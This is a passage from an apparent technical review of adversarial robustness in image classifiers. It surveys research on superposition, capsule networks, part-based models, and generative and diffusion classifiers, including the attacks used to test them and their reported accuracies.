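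But removing most of the overlap between class vectors barely improved robustness in these transformers, so that overlap is not what limits it. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they expect it to be the main cause mostly where capacity is limited. Their claim seems right for the toy networks. For photographs, the evidence shows that overlaps affect the form attacks take, but not that they make attacks possible.

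### What adversarial training does to the features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They ran a sparse autoencoder on a layer, worked out each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and computed an effective number of features:

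F = exp( −sum of pᵢ log pᵢ ).

F is 2 for two features with equal shares and about 1.4 for a 90/10 split. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units. When tasks were simple and networks had capacity to spare, adversarial training raised F while making the networks more robust. It lowered F on harder tasks or in smaller networks.

This counts against a simple rule that fewer features make a network more robust. It is weaker evidence against the idea that interference matters, because a network with spare dimensions may be able to add features without making them overlap harmfully. Both this measure and the one Gorton and Lewis used depend on sparse autoencoders, which can split one feature into several. Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions are linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but that it is still unclear how common the mechanism is in ordinary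 deep networks.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which features a network drops under adversarial training. He used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak, so that the weak ones stood in for non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack in.

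The explanation is attractive because it connects the superposition account to that of Ilyas and colleagues, but the experiment's setup nearly guarantees the result. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, and the strong features make the inputs long. The budget was therefore roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attacker could erase or invent one at will. Losing a weak feature also adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. Finally, this network has no labels to predict, whereas the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues are valuable to a classifier. It is harder to say whether training would drop features whose loss would substantially hurt the network's performance.

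### Features, use or capacity?

In the toy networks, every feature is a real property of the input, and the error arises when the network reads it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude more generally that the same feature can be robust or fragile, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that matter for the decision. If so, a non-robust feature need not be a fragile pattern in the photographs.

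That is closer to the position of Jetley and colleagues, who blamed the network's response. Their response curves also resemble interference. The readout is a sum, so before any threshold is applied, an overlapping feature adds the same amount whatever else is present. Similarly, the diamond stripes added about the same amount to the "frog" score in every photograph.

A network with too few dimensions can only partly improve how it reads its features. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two sparse features share one dimension. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as the features become sparser. More elaborate methods do better still. To recover every combination of k active features, a single linear readout needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with k², whereas a method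 that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a number that grows only roughly with k. In this sense, a network can use features more insightfully without a larger layer. However, all these methods rely on few features being active, and an attacker can break that assumption by making many features slightly active at once. It is not known whether a better readout would withstand an attack designed for it.

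So the fault in the toy networks is how they read their features, and they learn to read them this way because their capacity is limited. The fault and the capacity limit are hard to separate in practice, because this way of reading features is a sensible solution for the training data. Dropping 80 of the 100 features would remove the interference, but those features are useful on ordinary inputs.

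### What it would cost to remove

The direct remedy is to add dimensions. The toy network with 100 features would need 100 dimensions instead of its current 20. The number needed for photographs is unknown, because nobody knows how many features an image classifier uses. The classes alone can outnumber the dimensions, as in ResNet18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. Theorems on network size, discussed later, give other reasons to expect that robustness requires larger networks.

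Without extra dimensions, a network can reduce superposition only by representing less. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, networks must trade the capacity it provides for robustness. In the toy models, adversarial training is an inefficient way to make that trade. Elhage and colleagues found that it removed superposition completely only when the attacks were 80% as long as the inputs, which is enough for an attacker to almost replace the input.

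Attempts to separate features directly have reduced accuracy much less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tried to make each unit respond to a single kind of thing, either by forcing the network's outputs to be non-negative during training or by adding a sparse autoencoder afterwards. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting features. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 54.5% to 52.8% with the first method and 54.4% with the second. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, it fell from 66.8% to 66.7% and 66.2%. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 48.1% and 45.9% with the separated features, compared with 34.4% without them. The separated features were also more robust to random noise in the images.

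Neither benefit is good evidence of adversarial robustness, because wrong labels and random noise aren't chosen to exploit overlaps, as adversarial attacks are. The sparse autoencoder also sits on top of an unchanged network, so an attacker can still exploit any interference in the layers below.

Splitting a network's units may also raise its accuracy. In experiments described by Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues (2026) split each unit into several sparser ones while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. Units became less likely to respond to several unrelated things, and accuracy improved on logical tasks and in image classifiers. Random splits worked almost as well as planned ones, so much of the gain probably came from having more units with fewer connections each, rather than from finding the right features to separate. A designer could therefore widen a classifier this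 way without knowing what its features are, then attack it to see whether its robust accuracy had risen too.

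## Recognising objects by their parts

A designer can choose a network's features in advance, instead of leaving the network to separate its own, and require them to fit together. Parts of objects are the obvious choice. Such a network would count diamond stripes towards "frog" only if it also found a frog's head and legs in sensible places. This is one reading of the "more insightful" use of features that Jetley and colleagues called for. Capsule networks try to discover the parts from class labels alone, while part-based classifiers learn them from photographs in which people have outlined parts such as the head and legs.

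### Capsules and their votes

A single unit in an ordinary network outputs one number. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs together describe one thing, for example whether a wheel is present, where it is and how far it is turned. Anyone who knows the pose of a car's wheel (its position and orientation) can work out the pose of the car. Each part capsule similarly predicts the pose of every whole that the part might belong to, and each prediction is called a vote. The vote of part i for whole j is Wᵢⱼuᵢ, where uᵢ is the part's vector and Wᵢⱼ is a matrix that the network learns. The votes from a real car's wheels, doors and windscreen should be for nearly the same pose, but they would disagree if the same parts were scattered across a photograph.

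Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, combined the votes by a procedure known as routing by agreement:

1. Give each part equal weights for all the wholes.
2. For each whole, add up the weighted votes to get a vector s.
3. Keep the direction of s but change its length to |s|² / (1 + |s|²), which is always below 1. For a class, this length serves as the probability that the class is present.
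4. Take the dot product of each vote with the new vector for its whole, and add the result to a running score. A softmax over each part's scores gives its new weights. Return to step 2 and repeat for a few rounds.

Suppose three parts each cast one vote for "dog" and one for "frog", all of length 1. The "dog" votes all point the same way, while the "frog" votes point 120 degrees apart. With weights of one half, the "dog" votes add up to a length of 1.5, which step 3 shortens to 0.69. The next two rounds raise it to 0.80 and then 0.86. The "frog" votes cancel out, so their sum stays at zero in every round.

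*Matrix capsules with EM routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) describes a network in which each capsule has one unit for whether a part or object is present and a separate 4 × 4 matrix for its pose relative to the viewer. The network sends a capsule's output to the wholes that receive a tight cluster of votes for their pose.

Small changes to the votes in a capsule network can add up to a large one, because the network sums the votes. One capsule network for CIFAR-10 has 1,024 part capsules voting on ten classes. With equal weights of 1/10, moving every vote by 0.02 in a shared direction adds about 2 to the sum for a class, enough to raise its probability from zero to 0.81. This is the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues applied to pixels. It was reasonable to expect capsule networks to resist attack, because a faint pattern would have to make many parts agree on a pose,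 but agreement is good evidence only if an attacker can't shift all the votes at once.

### Attacking the votes

In an early test on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys in five classes, Hinton and colleagues reported that the capsule network in *Matrix capsules with EM routing* resisted white-box attacks far better than an ordinary convolutional network. Under an untargeted attack, the capsule network's accuracy never fell below 20%, while the ordinary network's fell well below it. But guessing among five classes would also give 20%. The capsule network also did no better than an ordinary one against adversarial examples made on a different network. Since its advantage disappeared when the attacker stopped using the network's gradients, we should suspect gradient masking.

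Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, tested this suspicion with an attack built for capsules. They thought the repeated rounds of routing were obscuring the gradient, so they left routing out of the attack. Their method averages the votes with equal weights, shortens the average as in step 3, and uses projected gradient descent to raise the loss on the result. The complete network, including routing, then classifies the attacked image.

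On CIFAR-10, attacks with a budget of about 8/255 reduced an ordinary 18-layer network's accuracy to 0%. A capsule network built on top of the same kind of network kept 17.3% accuracy under an attack on its final output, but only 4.83% under an attack on the votes. Its clean accuracy was 92.8%, about the same as the ordinary network's. In the attack on the final output, most votes for the correct class became almost perpendicular to that class's output vector, so they had little effect. Votes for the leading wrong class became longer and received larger weights. Routing therefore amplified the attacker's changes much as it amplifies real agreement.

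Adversarial training removed the capsule network's remaining advantage. An adversarially trained ordinary network kept 43.9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and scored 79.5% on clean images. The best capsule network, trained on attacks against both its output and its votes, kept 44.1% under the vote attack and scored 76.4% on clean images. On photographs of house numbers, the capsule network did slightly worse, at 34.9% against 36.1%. Gu, Wu and Tresp expected stronger attacks to lower the capsule figures further.

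Capsule networks can also be used to detect attacks. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, trained a capsule network to redraw each training image from the capsule of the correct class. To check a new image, the network redrew it from the capsule of the class it predicted, and the image was treated as an attack if the two differed too much. They found that an attacker who accounts for this check can get past it, but typically has to make the image resemble the other class. Qin, Frosst and colleagues, in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, also reported that attacks aimed at the detector succeeded much less often. The vote attack was considerably more successful. On small pictures of clothing, Gu and colleagues made the network misclassify 95.6% of the images, and 86.1% of all the images were both misclassified and undetected,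 although some undetected images had changed visibly.

There is also some doubt about whether routing checks how parts fit together. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) trained networks on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on digits that were rotated, stretched, slanted and shifted. A network that recognises digits by how their parts are arranged should do well on this test. The capsule network scored 79%, against 66% for the ordinary network in the original comparison. But that network was a weak baseline. A simple convolutional network that averages its responses over the whole image scored 94.1% with fewer than half as many weights as the capsule network. In a simplified capsule network, adding routing lowered the score from 93.6% to 90.1%.

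Routing did help with overlapping digits, though Gu, Tresp and Hu attribute this to extra capacity, and an ordinary network with large filters did even better. None of these tests involved an adversarial attack, so the paper's title is broader than its evidence. But the results weaken the reason for expecting capsules to be robust. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites a study in which every routing method proposed by then did worse than uniform or random routing.

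### Classifiers trained on labelled parts

Capsule networks have to find the parts by themselves. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, instead used photographs with outlined parts. In the first stage of their model, a segmentation network assigns every pixel to a part, such as a bird's head, or to the background. In the second, a tiny classifier predicts the class from this map alone. In one version, the classifier receives only five numbers per part: a confidence score, two coordinates for the centre, and the height and width. Both stages train together on class labels and part labels, and the model is only about 4% larger than ResNet-50, the 50-layer network it was compared with.

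Sitawarin and colleagues used adversarial training throughout their main comparison and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. They also used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a setting that balances robust accuracy against clean accuracy, and tuned it so that both models had high clean accuracy. Part-ImageNet here has 11 broad classes, Cityscapes has two (people and vehicles), and PASCAL-Part has five. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

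| Training and model | Part-ImageNet | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 74.7% / 37.7% | 79.5% / 68.4% | 47.1% / 37.8% |
| Standard adversarial training, five numbers per part | 86.5% / 39.2% | 94.2% / 69.9% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
| TRADES, ResNet-50 | 90.6% / 7.7% | 96.7% / 52.5% | 80.2% / 12.6% |
| TRADES, five numbers per part | 90.8% / 24.1% | 97.1% / 63.0% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

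With standard adversarial training, the part-based model is much more accurate on clean images but at most 1.5 points more robust. The larger robustness gains, between 10 and 17 points, appear when both models are tuned for clean accuracy. So using parts reduces the clean accuracy lost in gaining robustness, but doesn't raise the highest robust accuracy by much. The evidence is fairly good, because every step of the model has usable gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues also designed attacks on the segmentation stage, and none was more effective than AutoAttack.

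They then trained the same architecture without part labels. On Part-ImageNet, clean accuracy was 86.5% with the labels and 78.1% without them, but robust accuracy was slightly lower with the labels (39.2%) than without (39.9%). This counts slightly against the conjecture that finer labels make networks robust, although the theorem behind it concerns ordinary training.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, added an explicit check on how the parts fit. Their model, ROCK, also begins with a segmentation network. For each class, it keeps the largest connected region of each part and looks for pairs of regions that touch. People have written down in advance which pairs should touch, for example that a bird's torso should join its head and its legs. The score for class c is

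S = sum over expected links r of Nᵣ · mᵣ · Pᵣ / sum of Nᵣ.

Here mᵣ is 1 if the link is present and 0 if not, Pᵣ is the network's confidence summed over the pixels of the two parts, and Nᵣ is how often the link occurs in the training images. A missing leg therefore lowers a bird's score only slightly if legs are often hidden. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

Li and colleagues attacked ROCK with and without adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for ROCK and an ordinary ResNet-50, on datasets with 10 and 125 classes.

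| Training and attack budget | ResNet-50, 10 classes | ROCK, 10 classes | ResNet-50, 125 classes | ROCK, 125 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1/255 | 80.0% / 2.9% | 80.7% / 23.3% | 62.1% / 3.5% | 66.7% / 9.2% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 70.9% / 26.3% | 73.4% / 31.7% | 52.6% / 11.5% | 54.5% / 17.3% |

Without adversarial training, ROCK is clearly harder to fool than the ordinary network, with no loss of clean accuracy. But the attack budget in that row is an eighth of the usual one. Doubling it to 2/255 reduces ROCK's accuracy on the ten classes to 5.7%, so parts alone give almost no robustness by the usual standard. Parts add five or six points when combined with adversarial training, and ROCK also did better than a larger ordinary network with 101 layers.

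### Forged parts and scrambled parts

An attacker can forge parts because the segmentation network turns pixels into labels as a classifier does, and has the same weakness. In the examples Sitawarin and colleagues examined, successful attacks gave most of the object's pixels the wrong class but left the outlines of the parts intact. For example, a bird's head and torso might keep their shapes and stay joined, but be labelled as a turtle's. A check on the layout of the parts can't catch this, because the attack leaves the layout unchanged.

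The attacker does have to forge several parts at once, but this is easy under an L-infinity budget, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. Changing the head's pixels doesn't reduce how much the legs' pixels can change. An L2 budget is shared across the whole image. If forging each part takes a perturbation of length r, forging five parts in separate regions takes √5 · r, about 2.2 times as much. A consistency check should therefore help more against L2 attacks, or against a sticker that covers only one part. The main tests of both models used L-infinity budgets.

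An attacker may not need to forge a coherent object at all. The matching step in ROCK gives no gradient, so Li and colleagues designed five attacks that work around it:

- One copies the part labels of a different image.
- One turns the whole object into background.
- One pushes every pixel towards a random part, to break up the connected regions.
- One moves pixels away from their correct labels in any direction.
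- One ignores the matching step and attacks the rest of the score.

With a budget of 1/255, random labels lowered accuracy more than copied ones on both the 10-class and the 125-class sets. On the 10-class set, accuracy fell to 29.0% with random labels and 36.5% with copied ones. The rules make a false object harder to build, but the attacker can also exploit them, because the true class loses its score when the object's parts no longer touch.

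Even so, the rules seem to help. Li and colleagues removed ROCK's components one at a time and attacked each version, trained without adversarial examples, with projected gradient descent at 1/255. On ten classes, an ordinary network of similar design was 5.4% accurate. Labelling each pixel with its object, but not its part, raised this to 14.4%. Part labels raised it to 19.4%, and the full model with rules and weights reached 28.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.7% when they added the rules and weights, perhaps because the segmentation network had trained without them. At 2/255, part labels without rules did slightly worse than object labels (1.7% compared with 2.8%), so on this set the finer labels alone helped only against the smaller attack.

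Some of the gain from the rules could be gradient masking. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped design ROCK, warn in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that its step without a gradient may have led to an overestimate of its robustness. Attacks that only query the model were much weaker than the five adaptive ones, which is mildly reassuring. But none of the five uses a smooth approximation of the test for touching parts, so the next attack to try is one that does. An earlier system, UnMask, compared the detected parts with the predicted label and treated a mismatch as a sign of attack, but Sitawarin and colleagues point out that nobody had evaluated it against an attacker who knew about the check.

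### What the part labels cost

Outlining parts is slow. For PartImageNet++, 50 annotators spent a total of about 8,000 hours on 100 images from each of 910 ImageNet classes, or roughly five minutes per image. (The other 90 classes came from an earlier dataset.) At that rate, all 1.3 million training images in ImageNet would take about 114,000 hours. An object's parts are also not always clear. The designers used the Wikidata knowledge base to find the parts of a hammer, and asked volunteers about objects it didn't cover. They treated a flatworm as a single part. ROCK cannot handle objects without distinct parts, such as a basketball.

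Part labels that take less work to make are surprisingly effective. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the outlines with a box around each part, and then with a single point at its centre. On Part-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.1% with boxes and 82.6% with points, while robust accuracy stayed between 39% and 40%. On PASCAL-Part, using boxes lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points. They also found that a segmentation network could supply 90% of the part labels with almost no loss. In a similar test of ROCK without adversarial training, 50 classes had only ten part-labelled images each. ROCK's accuracy on those classes at 1/255 was 14.5%, compared with 19.4% with all the labels and 5.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

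Li, Liu and colleagues used their annotations differently, partly because earlier part-based defences had worked only with small, unusual datasets. They trained a segmentation network on the 100,000 labelled images and used it to label the parts in the rest of ImageNet. Then they added side branches to a conventional classifier that learned to predict the parts during training. They removed the branches afterwards, so the finished classifier is no larger or slower than before. They report that, with adversarial training, it was more robust on ImageNet than strong adversarially trained networks without part labels, both against the kind of attack used in training and against other kinds. This is a better test of whether part labels are useful at scale, and the classifier avoids ROCK's problem with missing gradients because it doesn't match parts against rules. But nothing in the classifier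 compares the parts when it makes a decision. The labels influence which features it learns, and any improvement in how it combines those features has to come from training.

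## Classifying by generating the image

Unlike part-based classifiers, which ignore whatever lies outside the labelled parts, a generative classifier has to account for every pixel. It learns what images of each class look like, well enough to produce new ones, and labels a photograph with the class that best explains the whole image. Researchers call this analysis by synthesis. Capsule networks also redrew images, but to detect attacks rather than to choose the label.

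### Weighing the stripes against the deer

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the likelihood, which is how probable the image x is among images of class y. It then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x).

Here p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the choice.

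Suppose "deer" and "frog" are the only classes for the photograph of a deer with faint diamond stripes. The stripes are 20 times as likely in a picture of a frog, while the legs, antlers and outline are 1,000 times as likely in a picture of a deer. If these pieces of evidence are independent, the whole image is 1,000/20 = 50 times as likely under the deer model. With equally common classes, "deer" gets a probability of 50/51, or 98%. Even if frogs were ten times as common as deer, "deer" would get 83%.

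The stripes could still change the classification if they were strong enough evidence, because the classifier multiplies likelihoods much as an ordinary one adds up scores. But a faint pattern is hopefully weak evidence, because a model that allows for small errors in every pixel should give a faintly striped deer about the same likelihood as a plain one.

### Ten networks that draw digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained one variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits. This kind of model has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder, which draws an image G(z) from such a list. To classify an image x, their method searches for the z that maximises, for each digit,

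−‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − a penalty for an unusual z,

where σ sets how much error the model tolerates. The search tries 8,000 random lists and improves the best one by 50 steps of gradient descent. The encoder could supply z directly, but an attacker could fool it like any other network, so Schott and colleagues used it only in training. The digit with the highest score wins.

Because the score depends on a distance, it can't change suddenly. Suppose, ignoring the penalty, that the best drawing of the correct digit is 2 units from the image and the best drawing of any other digit is 5 units away. Changing the image by a distance ε can increase the first distance by at most ε and reduce the second by at most ε, so the label can't change as long as ε is below (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. On the MNIST test images, bounds of this kind averaged 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with guarantees.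 The bounds rely on the search finding the closest drawing of each wrong digit, which is likely in such a small space but not certain.

Schott and colleagues attacked several classifiers under three norms. The third, L0, counts how many pixels the attacker changes. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks. In the binary versions, the classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white.

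| Classifier | Clean | L2 budget 1.5 | L-infinity budget 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, binary | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Generative classifier | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Generative classifier, binary | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The generative classifier resists L2 attacks far better than the other models, even though it never trained on attacked images. It does badly at the L-infinity budget, but that budget allows changes that are much larger in L2. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, and a length of 2.3 is already enough to make the classifier fail on half of the test images. The binary version does well at the L-infinity budget, but rounding the pixels alone takes an ordinary network to 64%, so much of that result comes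 from rounding rather than from generating images.

The adversarial examples are perhaps better evidence. Many of the smallest successful changes made the digit look to a person like something between the old class and the new one, as we would want from a classifier that responds to the whole shape.

The search for z gives an attacker no usable gradient, and Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might favour their model. They estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that don't need gradients, and designed an attack that steps towards the best drawing of a wrong digit. No single L2 attack reduced accuracy below 83%, but all of them combined reduced it to 80%. The testing was a serious effort for 2018, though a better attack could still lower that figure.

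### Why photographs are harder

On CIFAR-10, a preliminary version of the same method reached only 54% clean accuracy. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) found a reason for low accuracy besides the quality of the generated images. They used flow models, whose steps are reversible, so the likelihood can be calculated exactly.

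The likelihood measures how many bits it takes to describe an image. At about 3.5 bits per colour value, a CIFAR-10 photograph takes more than 10,000 bits. Knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to saves at most log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. Training for likelihood therefore hardly rewards a model for learning the difference between a deer and a frog, compared with learning the texture of grass. A flow model trained this way classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding an ordinary classification loss raised this to 83.2% but made the likelihood somewhat worse.

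Even a confident decision depends on a small difference between two huge numbers. A lead of about 20 bits over every other class is enough for a probability of 99.999%. The model has to explain the whole image, but nearly all of that explanation is the same for every class, so an attacker only has to change the small part that differs.

Fetaya and colleagues then blended pairs of real images from different classes. A good model should assign a very low likelihood to an image that is half deer and half truck. On MNIST, the likelihood dipped partway between the two images, and only 0.5% of the pairs stayed above the threshold for a plausible image at every step of the blend. On CIFAR-10, all 1,179 pairs stayed above it. The blends were on average slightly more likely than the photographs, and the same threshold rejected about a fifth of real test images.

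An attacker can follow this path with the boundary attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. With an L2 budget of only 33/255, it fooled the CIFAR-10 models on every image without triggering the threshold. A gradient attack adapted to the threshold succeeded on at most 6% of images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defence look robust.

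To find the cause, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. Classification accuracy stayed high, at 98%, but the blends again became as plausible as real images. This supports their explanation that detail unrelated to the class causes the problem. They did not report attacks on this dataset, so the link from plausible blends to successful attacks is an inference.

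They also proved that a nearly perfect generative model can be fragile. For example, suppose that in 3,072 dimensions, class A has one point in a thousand inside a ball of radius 1 and the rest in a thin shell reaching out to 1.01. Class B has one point in a million inside the ball and the rest far away. A point inside the ball is then 1,000 times as likely to be an A. Suppose a model is exactly right about B but spreads A evenly out to radius 1.01. Nearly all of that volume is in the shell, so the model puts only about 5 parts in 10¹⁴ of A inside the ball and labels every point there B, by odds of 20 million to one. An attacker can move any A from the shell into the ball with a change of 0.01. The model's likelihood for the input rises as it moves inward, so a check for implausible inputs doesn't help.

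The model's errors are tiny by the usual measures of fit. Better generative models therefore aren't guaranteed to be robust, although the proof doesn't rule out that some are.

### Denoising error as a stand-in for likelihood

Diffusion models have since become much better at producing photographs. Training adds random noise to an image and teaches a network to predict that noise, given the noisy image, the noise level and a class label. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

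Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned such a model into a classifier. They add noise n to the photograph at each noise level t and compute, for every class y,

score(y) = −average over t and n of wₜ · ‖predicted noise(noisy image, t, y) − n‖²,

where wₜ is the weight of each noise level. If the network predicts the noise better when it receives the label "deer" than when it receives "frog", the image is probably a deer. With the right weights, the score is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, up to a constant. A softmax over the scores gives the class probabilities.

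Chen and colleagues usually clean up the image before classifying it. They change each pixel value by at most 8/255, over five small steps, to make the image more probable under the diffusion model without using a label. They also trained a faster network that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once. The table gives their results on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The score-based classifier comes from *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) and computes the likelihood by following a related deterministic process.

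| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained on L-infinity attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 0.01 |
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.78 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 9.76 |
| Clean-up, then an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 0.10 |
| Clean-up, then the diffusion classifier | 88.18% | 80.07% | 84.76% | 9.86 |
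| Clean-up, then the fast diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 1.43 |

Their headline figure, 75.67%, is nearly five points above that of the best adversarially trained network they tested. The test used 512 images, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. On CIFAR-100, the classifier led the best adversarially trained network by more than ten points (53.12% against 42.67%). On a nine-class version of ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it led by less than two points. Both of these tests used fewer than 512 images.

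### The model, the noise or a weak attack?

The 35.94% is the most trustworthy robust accuracy for a diffusion classifier in the table, because AutoAttack can attack that version directly. An ordinary network would have almost no robust accuracy at this perturbation budget. The diffusion classifier therefore improves robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, but the gain is only about half of what adversarial training achieves.

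Any accuracy above that level depends on the clean-up step, which is harder to attack. Computing its exact gradient requires second derivatives and a lot of memory, so the standard test applied the step to the image but ignored it when computing the gradient. Chen and colleagues could compute the exact gradient only for a clean-up of one step instead of five. Accuracy was then 69.53%, compared with 69.92% using the approximation. The small difference is reassuring for one step, but the exact and approximate gradients could differ more over five.

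Randomness in the clean-up also matters a lot, because each step uses one randomly chosen noise level. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all the levels instead, the accuracy of an ordinary network on the cleaned-up images fell from 71.68% to 2.34%. They argue that the randomness smooths the classifier's decisions and doesn't merely confuse the attacker. In a test on 64 images, repeated attacks that averaged up to ten gradients were no more effective. The diffusion classifier still reached 73.24% with the less random clean-up, so randomness can't explain the whole result.

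Another experiment shows that noise alone isn't enough. Chen and colleagues trained the fast network directly on the labels, without asking it to denoise well. It classified 82.48% of test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. The score-based classifier, built on a model that did learn to denoise, also had 0%. Most likely, robustness needs both a network that has learned to denoise and a score averaged over many levels of noise. Heavy noise hides faint patterns, so the network can only use the larger shapes in the image. But the two classifiers differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

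Chen and colleagues also report that an ideal diffusion classifier has 100% robust accuracy. That ideal model is fitted to both the training and test images, with their correct labels. In effect, it looks up the nearest known photograph, so its accuracy is little evidence of how well a classifier would handle new images.

An attack that bends images slightly, instead of recolouring them, left the diffusion classifier's accuracy at 93.55%, exactly what it was on unaltered images. This is more likely because the attack was faulty than because the defence is perfect.

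Chen and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks of their own, including one that looks for adversarial images the clean-up step would leave unchanged. None was more effective than the standard test. They attacked a rival defence more strongly. This was DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean images for an ordinary classifier. By computing its exact gradients, they cut its robust accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%. That drop is a good reason to treat 75.67% as an upper limit until someone attacks all five clean-up steps the same way.

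### What the certificates cover

A certificate proves that no change to an image smaller than a certain radius can alter its label, so measuring robustness would no longer depend on attacks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first proved a limit on how fast the class probabilities can change as the image changes. This limit is too loose to certify an L2 radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.156.

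They got further with randomised smoothing, a general method that classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the winning class gets a share pA of the votes and the runner-up pB, the label is safe within an L2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and votes of 99% to 1%, R is 0.58. Ordinary classifiers do poorly on such noisy copies. Diffusion models train on noisy images anyway, and Chen and colleagues adapted the score to classify them directly.

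On CIFAR-10, this classifier had a clean accuracy of 91.2% and a certified accuracy of 82.2% at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. The previous best method reached 76.6% at 0.25. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 54.4% and a certified accuracy of 46.3% at 0.25.

These certificates apply to a different, smoothed classifier, so they don't confirm the earlier 75.67%. They also cover smaller changes, since a radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only against L-infinity changes of about 2/255. Covering 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, but the largest reported radius is 1.0.

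The guarantee comes from the noise, and the formula holds for any classifier, however it works inside. The diffusion model contributes by labeling the noisy copies correctly and by a wide margin. If it didn't, the guaranteed radius would be small or zero.

Voting on 10,000 noisy copies of one small photograph, at 1,000 noise levels for each of ten classes, takes 100 million runs of the network, though Chen and colleagues give the figure as a billion. They reduced the computation by comparing all classes on the same noisy copies and, on ImageNet, by discarding unlikely classes early.

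### From judging images to teaching classifiers

For handwritten digits, analysis by synthesis seems to be a more insightful use of features. A single list z has to produce the whole drawing, so a stray stroke counts towards an 8 only if the decoder can draw it together with everything else. Jetley and colleagues found no such dependence on context in ordinary networks. The case is weaker for photographs. The diffusion classifier also scores the whole image, but its modest robustness without the clean-up could come as much from averaging over noise as from checking how the features fit together. Plotting its "frog" score against the amount of diamond stripes, for many different photographs, would help distinguish these explanations.

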